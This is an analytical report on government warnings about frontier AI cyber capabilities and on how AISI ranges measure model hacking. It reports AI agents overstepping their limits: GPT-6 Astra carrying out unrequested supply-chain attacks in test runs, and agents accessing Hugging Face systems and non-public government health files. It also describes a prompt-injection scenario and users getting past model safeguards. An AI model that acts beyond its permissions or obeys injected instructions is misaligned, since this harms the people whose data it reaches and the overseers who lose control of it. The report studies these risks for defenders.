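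ASD's July advice differed in kind from its April advice. Patching does little to stop an agent that an organisation has installed itself and given a password. ASD recommended that organisations give agents only the permissions they need, have a person approve actions with serious consequences, log and monitor what agents do, isolate them from other systems, and increase their autonomy only as confidence grows.

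Suppose the clinic uses an AI agent to answer patients' emails, and the agent can open any medical record. Somebody sends an email with a hidden instruction to forward the records of all patients over 60. Security researchers call this prompt injection, and ASD listed it as a danger. The attacker would gain very little if the agent could see only the appointment calendar. If the agent needed a receptionist's approval before sending any record, the receptionist might notice the attack. The same two limits help when there is no attacker and the agent finds an unwelcome way to finish its job. ASD warned of that too, writing that organisations should not assume these systems "will always behave as intended".

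ASD used a mild word, "accessed", for what the models had done to Hugging Face's systems. The incident had given Australian defenders a striking reason to be wary of AI agents, but ASD still encouraged organisations to adopt them, starting with low-risk uses. It referred readers to *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, recent guidance from the Five Eyes agencies.

By late September ASD had also published an alert, *Risks of AI misalignment to Australian organisations*, with advice on how to reduce the risk. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues something other than what its developers or users intended. The agency had not mentioned this possibility in April.

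### August: questions for directors

On 5 August the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) and the Australian Institute of Company Directors (AICD), a membership body for board members, published guidance for directors and senior leaders. On its website, ASD labels its April and July notes as being for businesses of every size and for government, but only people who run computer systems could have carried out most of that advice. A director can, however, ask the chief executive how long the company takes to install patches, and refuse to accept a vague answer.

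The guidance is therefore organised around questions for management. Two of these are whether the board has reviewed how much risk it is willing to accept, and which parts of the business would be most exposed if somebody used a frontier AI model to look for weaknesses. Others are whether the company could still detect and respond to attacks that took hours instead of days, and whether it could keep its most important services running while a critical system was down. ASD and AICD also asked boards to consider who owns the AI companies they rely on and whether a foreign government could influence those companies, a concern that did not appear in the April notes.

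After the questions comes a list of priorities:

- **Immediate:** reduce what is exposed to attack, and fix known flaws.
- **Short-term:** replace legacy systems, tighten logins and permissions, and prepare for incidents.
- **Medium-term:** adopt AI for defence.
- **Longer-term:** build systems that are secure by design.

The list shows a board what to pay for first more clearly than the Five Eyes statement did. It would be even better if it specified how long "short-term" is, because that heading includes the slow work of replacing legacy systems.

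ASD and AICD cited no tests or incidents, which is understandable in a document for directors, but they made stronger claims than ASD had made before. They wrote that frontier AI models "are currently, and will continue to, fundamentally transform" attack and defence. In June, ASD had only forecast this change, and it did not point to anything that had happened since then to justify the stronger claim. ASD might have cited the Hugging Face incident, but the guidance doesn't mention it.

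The ASD and AICD guidance is also imprecise in saying that frontier AI models have been widely available since early 2023. This is true of the category, but the models of 2023 could do little of what worried ASD in 2026. A director could conclude from the sentence that the company has already faced this danger for three years.

The AICD (2026) published its own summary a day later. It told directors not to panic, and to stop treating cyber security as a technical matter they can delegate. It also conceded that many small businesses and charities would not be able to follow every step. It told its members that ASD's "considerable intelligence gathering and technical expertise" had informed the questions. This is probably true, but directors have to take it on trust, because nothing in the guidance visibly depends on intelligence, and a competent security consultant could have written the same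 questions from news reports.

### The separate channel to government departments

ASD advises organisations, but the Department of Home Affairs makes the protective security rules for the Australian government's own departments. Its Protective Security Policy Framework sets out how government bodies must protect their people, information and property. The framework binds departments and other bodies that are legally part of the Commonwealth. It is recommended practice for government-owned companies and corporations, and it does not cover private firms. The framework also makes ASD's Information Security Manual compulsory for departments.

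Home Affairs addressed frontier AI in the framework's Policy Advisory 001-2026. Advisories explain how to apply the framework and carry less force than the department's formal directions. In this one, the department warned of a "vulnerability storm", a more vivid phrase than any in ASD's notes. The phrase presumably means a period when AI finds flaws faster than organisations can deal with them. Microsoft's 206 patches in one month give some idea of the workload this would create for staff in a large department.

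The comparison to a storm also implies that the danger will pass, which may be partly right. If AI models mostly find flaws that have been in old software for years, the supply should shrink as suppliers repair them. ASD had made a similar point on 9 April, when it wrote that using the models to repair software eventually makes it harder to exploit. But developers keep writing new code with new flaws, so it would be unwise to assume that the danger will pass quickly.

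Home Affairs also told agencies that they do not need the most advanced models to protect themselves, much as ASD and New Zealand's cyber centre did. A security team that cannot get access to Mythos Preview can therefore start with the tools it is already allowed to buy instead of waiting.

### October: "the defining force"

On 27 October the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) released its seventh annual cyber threat report, which covers the year to 30 June 2026. The *Annual Cyber Threat Report 2025-26* opens with three "key actions", the first of which is that Australian organisations "must embrace AI to improve resilience" while preparing for its malicious use. In *Enterprise Cyber Incident Costs Surge 219% in 2025 says ACSC*, the trade magazine IDM listed four priorities from the previous edition, the *Annual Cyber Threat Report 2024–2025* (2025), none of which is about AI: keep proper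 logs of events, replace legacy technology, choose products that are secure by design, and adopt encryption that future quantum computers cannot break.

AI moved to the top of the Australian Signals Directorate's report within a year, but the agency's claim about AI changed much less. In the 2024–25 edition, published in October 2025, the agency had already written that AI "almost certainly" enables attackers to work faster and on a larger scale. Mythos Preview did not become public until half a year later.

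Most journalists in 2026 picked out the claim that AI had been "the defining force in the cyber threat landscape over the past year". *Australia warns of 'unprecedented' AI threat*, an AFP story in The Straits Times, attributed those words to the report. But *Australia's spies are sharing intelligence with hacking targets* (Martin, 2026) pointed out that they come from the foreword by the defence minister, Richard Marles. ASD published the foreword and presumably agrees with it, but a minister introducing a report can be more emphatic than an intelligence assessor can. Unlike "almost certainly", which expresses a degree of confidence, "defining force" is a judgement about importance, and it's hard to say what evidence would count against it.

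The foreword also seems to contradict the body of the report. According to Martin, ASD acknowledged in the report that AI has "not introduced new cyber threats", while Marles wrote in the foreword that "new threats have emerged" in recent weeks from the unintended actions of AI agents and from model testing. Timing may explain the difference, since ASD was reporting on the year to June and Marles was writing after the Hugging Face incident. Marles named no examples, but in September the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, had said that an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to files on a government health statistics site in June. Security researchers questioned his description.

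The report apparently does not count attacks that used AI separately. ASD gave totals for all incidents, and none of the figures that Martin and other journalists took from the report separates out those attacks. According to Xinhua's *Australian cyber incident responses up 21 pct year-on-year* (2026), ASD's cyber security centre responded to 1,524 incidents, up from 1,253 the year before. The Polish technology site Spider's Web warned in *Oszustwo co 6 minut. Przerażający raport wywiadu o nowej broni cyberprzestępców* (2026) that these totals describe the general level of threat and that AI is only one factor.

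It would be easy to put the 22% increase next to the minister's phrase and conclude that AI caused it. There are good reasons not to:

- ASD itself thinks the increase "likely" reflects better awareness and a greater willingness to report, according to Martin.
- Incidents had already risen by 11% in the year before, as IDM reported.
- Only the last 12 weeks of the reporting year came after Anthropic's announcement, and in those weeks few people had access to the model.
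- Other numbers did not rise. Xinhua reported that incidents involving national security or systems of national significance fell from 50 to 23, and that the number of cybercrime reports from the public stayed about the same, at 82,000.

These figures also don't rule out that AI made a difference. It could have made many of the 1,524 attacks cheaper or faster, and a count of attacks would not reflect that.

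ASD did describe some individual cases. The case most relevant to its warnings, according to Spider's Web, is a criminal group that used an American company's AI tools to automate part of its attacks until the company disrupted it in 2025. In others, criminals used faked videos of celebrities to sell worthless investments, or copied an Australian broadcaster's website and filled it with invented articles. AI makes this kind of deception easier, and the harm is real, but these cases aren't evidence that anyone is using a frontier model to find software flaws, the threat ASD had been warning about since April.

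Martin made a similar objection to the report's most practical claim. ASD wrote that defenders once had months to install a patch and now have days, or sometimes hours, but provided no data that directly linked the change to AI. Information Age's *AI is killing off entry-level cybersecurity jobs* presents the claim as part of a forecast that growing use of AI tools will shorten the time further over the next 12 months. Unlike the June forecast, this one has an end date, but to check it, ASD would have to publish how long attackers typically take to exploit a newly announced flaw, this year and next.

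ASD had also begun to revise the advice itself. In April it had recommended the Essential Eight as a sound baseline against AI-enabled attacks. On 15 October it introduced the "ASD Essentials", which it described on its news page as building on the Essential Eight and suited to "modern technology environments". The news item doesn't mention AI, so the new scheme shouldn't be read as an admission that the Essential Eight had failed.

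### Quick and open, with little evidence of its own

ASD was right to publish its first note after only two days, because waiting three weeks for AISI's results would have left Australian businesses to learn about the model from headlines. A critic can say that ASD lent a government's authority to a company's unconfirmed claims about its own product, and many readers will have remembered the warning but forgotten the words "According to Anthropic". But the note did little harm if Anthropic was exaggerating, because most of the advice was worth following anyway. ASD was also right to follow up with a second note that covered the weaknesses of the tests as well as their results. The pages for 9 and 30 April link to each other, so readers can tell which is later.

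The lack of evidence from ASD's own work is a more serious criticism, and it grew stronger during the year. Nobody could have expected such evidence in April, but by August ASD was making claims about what malicious actors were doing, and by October its minister was calling AI the defining force of the year. Tests by AISI or Mozilla can show what a model is able to do, but not what criminals in Australia are doing with it. ASD ought to know more about that than almost anyone, since by its own description it responds to attacks on Australian organisations every day.

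ASD may usually be unable to tell whether an attacker used AI, since using AI to write an exploit need not leave any trace. If so, ASD could say that. It could sort its 1,524 incidents into those with signs of AI use, those without, and those where its investigators couldn't tell, and publish such counts each October. Even if nearly all the incidents fell into the last group, the public would learn how much anyone knows about the trend.

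## What laboratory tests measure and how warnings use them

Developers, private security companies and AISI have all tested whether frontier AI models can find and exploit vulnerabilities. The tasks in these tests differ so much that the same model can score 100% on one test and 39% on another. Readers therefore need to know which test a warning is based on in order to judge it.

The clinic with the faulty booking page can illustrate three kinds of test. In a single-task test, a researcher gives the model a copy of that page and asks for one thing, such as a record it should not be able to read. In a cyber range test, the researcher simulates the clinic's whole network, including its website, staff computers and file servers, and asks the model to work its way to the most sensitive part. In a search for unknown flaws, the researcher gives the model the booking software that real clinics use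 and asks it to find flaws.

Success means something different in each kind of test. A single task has an answer that the researcher already knows, so a program can mark it. A range also has a known goal, but the model must get many steps right in a row to reach it. A search has no answer known in advance, so it succeeds when somebody reproduces what the model found and the software's maintainers agree that it is a flaw. Even then, nobody knows how many flaws the model missed.

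### Single tasks

Security researchers call many single tasks "capture the flag" challenges, after competitions in which players look for a hidden piece of text. Claude Mythos Preview scored 68.6% on AISI's expert-level set, according to the gentic news article *GPT-5.5 Ties Claude Mythos in Enterprise Cyber Attack Tests, AISI Finds*. That was well ahead of two other recent models, GPT-5.4 (52.4%) and Claude Opus 4.7 (48.6%). But GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released within about three weeks of Anthropic's announcement, scored 71.4%.

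Developers often quote single-task scores, which can mislead. When it launched GPT-6 Astra in September, OpenAI claimed a score of 100% on ExploitBench. The test is hard to pass. According to MindFort, a security vendor, it uses 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages, and the model has to get its own code to run in real versions of the browser. But all 20 flaws were already known. On a version of the test rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, the score was 39.0%, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post. On ExploitGym, a harder test, it was 42.4%.

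The model may have done worse on recent flaws because its training data described the older ones, or the recent ones may be harder to exploit. Either way, 39% is the more useful number for a defender. It is also worrying, because an attacker needs only one working exploit and many organisations take longer than three months to install a patch.

Irregular, a company that tests models for developers, compared GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The newer model's average success rate on individual network attack tasks was 100%, compared with 94% for the older one. On finding and exploiting flaws, the rates were 100% and 85%. Evasion, which means avoiding detection, matters a great deal outside the laboratory, but scores on it hardly improved, from 51% to 52%.

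### The Last Ones: 32 steps through a company network

AISI's best-known range is The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) describes the network as small and weakly defended. AISI planted a route through it for models to find. The network had no defenders, no alarms, and no software watching individual computers for intruders. A run counts as complete only if the model gets through all 32 steps.

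According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, no publicly released model, including Claude Opus 4.6, had completed a run before April 2026. That month, Mythos Preview completed three runs out of ten.

The Australian Signals Directorate passed on AISI's explanation of the result. Mythos Preview was not dramatically better than earlier models at individual tasks, but it was the first to link them into a complete intrusion. This may sound contradictory, but some simple arithmetic shows how both can be true. Suppose a model has the same chance *p* of getting through each step, and one failure ends the run. It then completes the attack with probability *p*³²:

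| Success rate per step | Chance of completing all 32 steps |
| --- | --- |
| 90% | 3% |
| 96% | 27% |
| 98% | 52% |
| 99% | 72% |

If a model's success rate on each step rises from 90% to 96%, it goes from almost always failing to complete the range to completing it more than a quarter of the time. These figures are only an illustration, because real steps vary in difficulty and a model can often try again after a failure. But they show why one model after another can fail to complete a range before one that is only somewhat better completes it.

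The result also depends on how much computing AISI pays for. A model works through an attack by producing text, which developers measure in tokens, or pieces of words. Mythos Preview improved as AISI let it use more tokens, and was still improving at the highest limit AISI tested. Three out of ten is therefore the result for one budget, and an attacker who spent more might do better.

### How much ten runs can tell

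In May, AISI tested a later version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten runs, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The same article reports that GPT-5.5 completed it in three of ten. Earlier, gentic news had reported two for GPT-5.5, which may come from a separate set of runs.

It is tempting to conclude that the later version of Mythos Preview was twice as good. Ten runs are too few for that. A standard way to show the uncertainty is the Wilson interval, which gives the range of true success rates that fit reasonably well with what the tester saw. For *k* successes in *n* runs, with *q* = *k*/*n* and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the ends of the interval are:

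(*q* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*q*(1 − *q*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For three successes in ten runs, the interval is (0.492 ± 0.343)/1.384, or about 11% to 60%. For six in ten it is about 31% to 83%, so the two intervals overlap a great deal. If the two versions were equally good and nine of the 20 runs were going to succeed anyway, chance alone would give the later version six or more of those nine successes about 18% of the time.

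| Model | Range | Complete runs | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| GPT-5.5, earlier figure | The Last Ones | 2 of 10 | 6–51% |
| GPT-5.5, later figure | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, May | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, May | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 74–100% |
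| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 76–100% |

The later version of Mythos Preview was probably better, but the best evidence for this comes from a different range, Cooling Tower. It simulates an industrial control system, which is a kind of operational technology (computers that control physical equipment). No model had completed Cooling Tower before the May version did so in three of ten runs. The small number of runs matters less here because one complete run is enough to show that a model can complete the range, although many more would be needed to measure how reliably it does so.

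The Cooling Tower result also made part of ASD's advice out of date. On 30 April, ASD had told Australians that Mythos Preview often failed to make progress where a network was divided into separate parts, particularly between office computers and operational technology, and that it needed prompting from a person. ASD took this as a sign that existing defences still slow AI down. That may well be right, since the May version also failed seven times out of ten. But a power station operator who had concluded from the April note that models could not yet get through a simulated industrial system on their own would have been wrong within weeks.

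### Zero Energy

AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the American security company SpecterOps. The British NCSC helped review its security design. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the range tests whether a model can find and exploit a route through a company network in which nobody has deliberately planted one. The fictional company does sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the network separates office, management and research systems, gives administrators a dedicated workstation, and runs automated protection on the computers.

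Without any hints, the models had to take administrative control of the research systems and prove it by producing a stored form of the administrator's password. Nothing else counted as success, so a model that moved through half the network without producing this proof would have failed.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that finished, and an infrastructure problem cut short the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Twelve successes in a row are much stronger evidence of reliability than three successes in ten, because a model that succeeded only 75% of the time would succeed in all 12 runs only about once in every 30 sets of 12.

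When two models succeed on every attempt, they get the same score, but they can still be compared by time and cost. Help Net Security reports that GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. The newer model was nearly three times as fast, and OpenAI released it only about two and a half months after the older one.

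AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. It had also repeatedly raised its forecasts of cyber capability during the year, but the models still exceeded them, as CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reported. The Five Eyes agencies had cited no such forecast in June, but AISI's is at least one documented expectation that the models exceeded.

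### What made Zero Energy easier or harder than a real network

The most serious weakness AISI disclosed in its test was a setup error that let the models reach internal systems from the start, though without login credentials. AISI had meant them to break in through the company's outward-facing systems first. The result therefore shows what the models can do once they are partly inside, but gives little evidence about whether they could have got in.

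AISI and others list further differences between the range and a real company. Some of them helped the models and some held them back.

| Feature of the test | Likely effect on the models' success |
| --- | --- |
| Access to internal systems from the start | Raised it |
| Developer's cyber safeguards switched off | Raised it, compared with public use |
| No security team to notice and respond | Raised it |
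| Some Windows protections switched off; no patches from September 2026 or later | Raised it |
| No old, forgotten or badly kept systems | Lowered it |
| No real staff to deceive | Lowered it |
| No human expert to help the model | Lowered it |
| No access to the internet | Lowered it |
| No cloud services | Unclear |

The rows in the table don't all matter equally. The absence of a security team probably matters most, because the median run took GPT-6.2 Astra more than 15 hours, and a company that monitors its network around the clock would have had that long to notice the attack. Many companies don't, though, and for them a test without a security team is realistic.

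Switching off the safeguards is the right way to measure a model's capability, as long as nobody presents the result as what a member of the public could do. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, with its safeguards on, refuses 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but the model still doesn't refuse about one request in 12. If each attempt were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in about eight tries. The attempts aren't independent, though, and OpenAI also monitors accounts and restricts the ones it considers risky.

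OpenAI responded to AISI's results by stressing that the institute had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra. It said the public version had stricter protections and that customers must pass further checks to get wider access, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*.

### Was it a step change?

AISI reported that both Astra models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which it had never seen a model do in its ranges. This is the best reason to think the models did something new, because they were solving problems that nobody had solved for them. A better score alone could come from doing the old things more reliably.

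The jump from failing every run to passing every run is weaker evidence of a large improvement than it looks because, as with the 32 steps, a pass-or-fail score on a long task can jump from near zero to near 100% while the underlying skill improves gradually. Irregular's results fit this explanation, since GPT-5.6 Sol had already scored 94% on the individual network attack tasks but never completed Zero Energy. Judging the size of the improvement would require knowing how far GPT-5.6 Sol got before it failed, since usually stopping one step short would mean the change was small, while never completing the first step would mean it was large.

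Irregular also concluded that GPT-6 Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". But AISI calls Zero Energy a hardened network, and the same model beat it every time. Irregular probably means something stricter by "fully hardened". Zero Energy follows many good practices, but AISI had turned off some of its protections, left it without defenders and mistakenly let the models past the outer layer.

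OpenAI uses the word to define the highest level of danger in its safety rules. In August, OpenAI wrote that a model is "Critical" for cyber security if it can find and exploit zero-days in many hardened, critical real-world systems without human help. A model is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI gave both Astra models this rating. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI said its results support the rating.

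Zero Energy resembles the second part of that definition, since the models had only a goal and worked out new techniques themselves. It is much weaker evidence about finding zero-days in many real systems. MindFort reports that GPT-6 Astra found and combined two zero-days during pre-release testing, and that OpenAI reported them to the maintainers. These finds are impressive, but two flaws do not show that the model can find zero-days in "many" systems.

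### Tests of what a model does unasked

The tests described so far measure whether a model can do what a tester asks. AISI has also tested whether a model does things nobody asked for. In September, The Next Web reported that GPT-6 Astra, with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off, carried out an unrequested supply-chain attack in 29.2% of AISI's runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software they get from someone else. Everything in the test was simulated, and the targets were outside the limits the model had been given.

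Gooding, in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, found this somewhat funny because OpenAI had promoted the new model as better at respecting the boundaries of a task. The test result and OpenAI's claim could both be true if the model behaves better in ordinary work and worse in hacking tests. For a company considering installing an AI agent, this kind of test is arguably more relevant than Zero Energy, because it bears on what the company's own agent might do even when no criminal is involved.

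### March: a warning in the form of advice

In March 2026, before most people had heard of Mythos Preview, AISI and the NCSC published a joint blog post on how defenders could use AI to make systems harder to attack, to detect and investigate threats, and to automate the response. AISI introduced the post in *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, citing its own recent research in which AI agents were making rapid progress on realistic attack scenarios.

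AISI's introduction gives no figures and mentions no limits of the research. It omits the fact that no publicly released model had yet completed the 32-step network. These omissions did little harm, since the two organisations asked readers only to prepare to use AI, and the general claim about progress was true. Mythos Preview completed the network a month later.

In the introduction, AISI also makes the more doubtful claim that organisations could lay foundations now to help "retain a defender advantage" as AI improves. This assumes that defenders had the advantage to begin with, which AISI's ranges could not have shown because they contain no defenders.

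### December: "a major step change"

Zero Energy led to a much stronger warning. On 1 December, the day AISI published its results, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, wrote an accompanying blog post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. He wrote that the "unrelenting progress" of frontier models changes the risk calculation for every organisation.

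Haigh included the most important limits of the test, which the June statement did not. He wrote that nobody should read the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or as evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

He then went beyond the test, writing that it was "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could on their own compromise some British company networks, particularly those that do not meet official standards such as Cyber Essentials, a government-backed scheme for basic security. According to KBY Technologies, he also thought that such attacks would probably be detectable, though this helps only if someone is monitoring the network.

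The models beat a network that was more secure than many real ones, so they should be able to beat some of the weaker real ones too. Haigh could judge how weak real networks are from the security practices that the NCSC commonly sees. A cyber agency has this kind of knowledge, unlike a laboratory, and it makes the December warning better than most earlier ones.

But an attacker still has to get into a weak network on the internet, a step that the argument skips and that Zero Energy did not test as AISI had intended. According to Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, AISI says that an attacker would need to gain initial access and to avoid or outpace any defenders. AISI plans to test the next version from two starting points, one outside the network and one inside. Until then, the claim about British companies depends at least as much on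 the NCSC's experience as on the test.

The claim is also so broad that it would be true of a model that could break into only one British network in a thousand. Criminals already break into a proportion of British networks every year without AI. A board would want to know whether the NCSC means one network in a hundred or one in three.

Haigh also wrote that models with published parameters will probably reach a similar level during 2027, and that risk analyses from 2025 or earlier are probably out of date. A company can check the date of its last risk analysis to see whether it needs a new one.

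### How the press reported the December test

Several headlines gave the time as five hours, based on the fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median run took nearly three times as long. The headline figure is more reasonable than that gap suggests, because an attacker can run many copies of a model at once and needs only the quickest to succeed. Twelve runs at the median price would cost about $2,000.

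Infosecurity Magazine wrote that the evaluation showed the two Astra models were far better than Claude Mythos Preview at finding attack paths. The comparison may be true, but AISI's published results for Zero Energy cover only three models, all from OpenAI. Mythos Preview's results come from easier ranges, and AISI says it expects to test other developers' models later. Mathur described Zero Energy as an attack on a "small, weakly defended company network", which is how AISI describes The Last Ones. But he began his article with the difference between breaking into a network and starting inside it, which many other writers left for the end or did not mention.

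### Advice that the test did not examine

In its December advice, the NCSC put the internet-facing edge of a company's network first. It told organisations to disconnect whatever does not need to be online, know who is responsible for the rest, and deal with vulnerabilities there within hours, whereas CISA allows up to three days.

However, a setup error let the models in Zero Energy bypass the network's outer edge, and AISI did not compare networks with fast and slow patching. The test therefore does not directly support the first item on the NCSC's list. It gives some indirect support, because keeping a model out matters more if a model that gets inside succeeds nearly every time. But the same result could equally justify putting a security team first, since the range had none and the NCSC expects such attacks to be detectable.

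Haigh acknowledged that none of the advice was new but said it had become more urgent. Zero Energy does give companies a reason to hurry, but AISI would have to run the range again, adding one defence at a time, to find out which measure would have stopped the models.

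## What an agency can know for itself, and what it depends on others for

When Peter Haigh warned British companies in December, he relied on AISI's test to describe what the Astra models could do, and on the NCSC's own experience to describe how weak many British networks are. AISI needed OpenAI to provide the models for its test. Most warnings about frontier AI similarly combine evidence from several organizations, each with its own reasons to share or withhold it.

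### Five sources of evidence

| Source | What it can establish | Who can check it | The provider's interest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The developer's account | What the model did in the company's own tests | Outsiders with access to the model; anyone, once a flaw is patched and public | Selling the model and avoiding restrictions on it |
| Another government's tests | What the model can do on set tasks | The developer; other testers who get the same model and tasks | Keeping access to future models |
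| The agency's own tests | What the model finds in systems the agency knows well | Usually nobody outside government | Justifying its advice and budget |
| Classified intelligence | Who plans to attack, and with what tools | Allied agencies and cleared overseers | Protecting its sources |
| Incident reports | What attackers did to known victims | The victim and the investigators | Limiting embarrassment and liability |

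Whether a developer gains by making its model sound dangerous depends on the circumstances. In April, Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview as too good at hacking to release. In June, the US government objected that users could get around the safeguards on Fable 5, a newer model. Anthropic replied in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the technique had turned up only minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could also find. Both accounts may be true, since they concern different models and tasks, but Anthropic benefited from making a strong claim in April and a modest one in June.

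Some developers are giving outsiders more access. In November, OpenAI agreed to give four organisations "deep access" to its internal models and systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. They will mainly study whether the models work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would catch it, so a cyber agency that wants to verify a company's count of software flaws will still need someone else to do it.

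AISI has no model to sell, and it has published results that developers probably didn't welcome, including a report on "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by Anthropic's Mythos 5. Its weakness is that a company or a foreign government can stop it from testing the next model.

An agency can avoid this middleman by using a model to test its own systems. However, *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence*, a guest commentary by Aybars Tuncdogan for the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that the model's provider would then receive sensitive source code and system plans. The provider's staff, security and even future owners would therefore matter to national security. Tuncdogan suggests a British-controlled platform that sends ordinary work to the best commercial models and secret work to models on government machines. The models on government machines would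 probably be weaker, so the government would learn less about what the best models could do to its most important systems.

An agency can learn what hostile governments intend from intelligence, but not from tests. In its annual report for 2024–25, ASD (2025) said it had given the government intelligence on the intentions of foreign adversaries. The Inspector-General can see such material, but checks whether ASD acts lawfully and properly, not whether its forecasts are accurate. Ministers also hear more than the public does. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) mentions reports that the heads of MI5, MI6 and GCHQ had warned ministers about hostile states and terrorists using AI against sensitive infrastructure.

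Incident reports ought to be an agency's strongest evidence, but even these can depend on a developer. OpenAI told the Australian government only in September that one of its agents had got into the government's health statistics site in June, according to UA.News' *Sztuczna inteligencja staje się zagrożeniem dla bezpieczeństwa narodowego* (2026). The agent had accessed non-public files, and for about three months the government's knowledge of this depended on when a foreign company chose to disclose it. On 10 November the government published 18 recommendations, including compulsory reporting of dangerous AI behaviour.

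### Who had Claude Mythos Preview

Government "access" to a model can mean that a company briefs officials about it, lets them test it before release, or lets them use it to search their own networks for flaws. Of these, only testing and using the model give an agency evidence of its own.

| Country | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 in June | Mythos 5.1 at its September launch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
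| United States | NSA and a Commerce Department testing centre by April; CISA only briefed | Selected organisations from late June | Selected organisations |
| United Kingdom | AISI by April, and intelligence officials through it | Barred | Withheld |
| Australia | Government bodies from June | Barred | Withheld |
| New Zealand | The NCSC, according to B2B News; its own June release names no model | Barred | Withheld |

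American agencies reportedly had unequal access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 19 April cited two unnamed sources who said that the NSA was using the model. At the time, the Pentagon, which oversees the NSA, was arguing in court that Anthropic's tools threatened national security. Two days later, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that CISA, which advises American banks and power plants on their defences, did not have the model. CISA had by then lost more than a third of its staff, but Axios' sources did not say whether that was why it lacked access.

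Australia joined Project Glasswing when Anthropic added about 150 organisations in 15 countries, Libatique reported in *Australia gets AI tool too dangerous for public release* after the announcement on 4 June. Anthropic had previously briefed Australia's central bank, its Treasury and 170 representatives of systems of national significance. So when ASD published its notes in April, Australian officials could hear about the model from Anthropic but, by this account, could not run it.

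### The suspension of June 2026

On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to bar every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including the company's own foreign staff. Anthropic could not immediately block only foreign nationals, so it switched both models off for all customers. The order made no exception for allied governments. It covered British officials even though, according to Anthropic, Britain's AISI had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before its launch.

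Anthropic said that the letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Mint's *Trump administration clears Anthropic to roll out Claude Mythos 5* gave two reported reasons: Anthropic had given Mythos to a South Korean telecommunications firm that American officials believed had ties to China, and both Amazon and the NSA had raised concerns that users could bypass Fable's safeguards. If so, the NSA helped bring about a decision that cut off its partners ten days before it signed a joint warning with them about frontier AI.

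In late June, the US government let more than 100 American companies and institutions use Mythos 5 again and give their foreign employees access. It lifted the controls altogether on 30 June. TechCentral's *Washington backs down on Anthropic AI export curbs*, a Reuters story, reported that commerce secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose them. Anthropic restored Fable to the public but Mythos only to certain American organisations. Information Age's *Australia regains Anthropic's Fable AI* reported that Australian agencies still had not regained Mythos in early July, so ASD lacked a model that Australians working for approved American companies could use.

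Reports of what Australia lost are not entirely consistent. Information Age wrote that Australian agencies had received a preview version of Mythos about two weeks before the ban, but the order covered Mythos 5, and Anthropic said its other models were unaffected. The company may have already moved its partners to the newer model, or people may have been using "Mythos" as a name for both. On 23 June, during the suspension, the head of New Zealand's NCSC said that it "is accessing frontier AI models". The NCSC's release did not name the models, but B2B News reported that the centre had Mythos through Project Glasswing.

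Allied governments responded mildly in public. ASD told Information Age that it remained committed to working with the United States. The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the suspension had raised the issue of technological sovereignty and pointed to a £1.1 billion government investment in AI chips, according to AM.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida*. Neither response would have helped a security team that had planned to use the model in July.

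### Washington's first look

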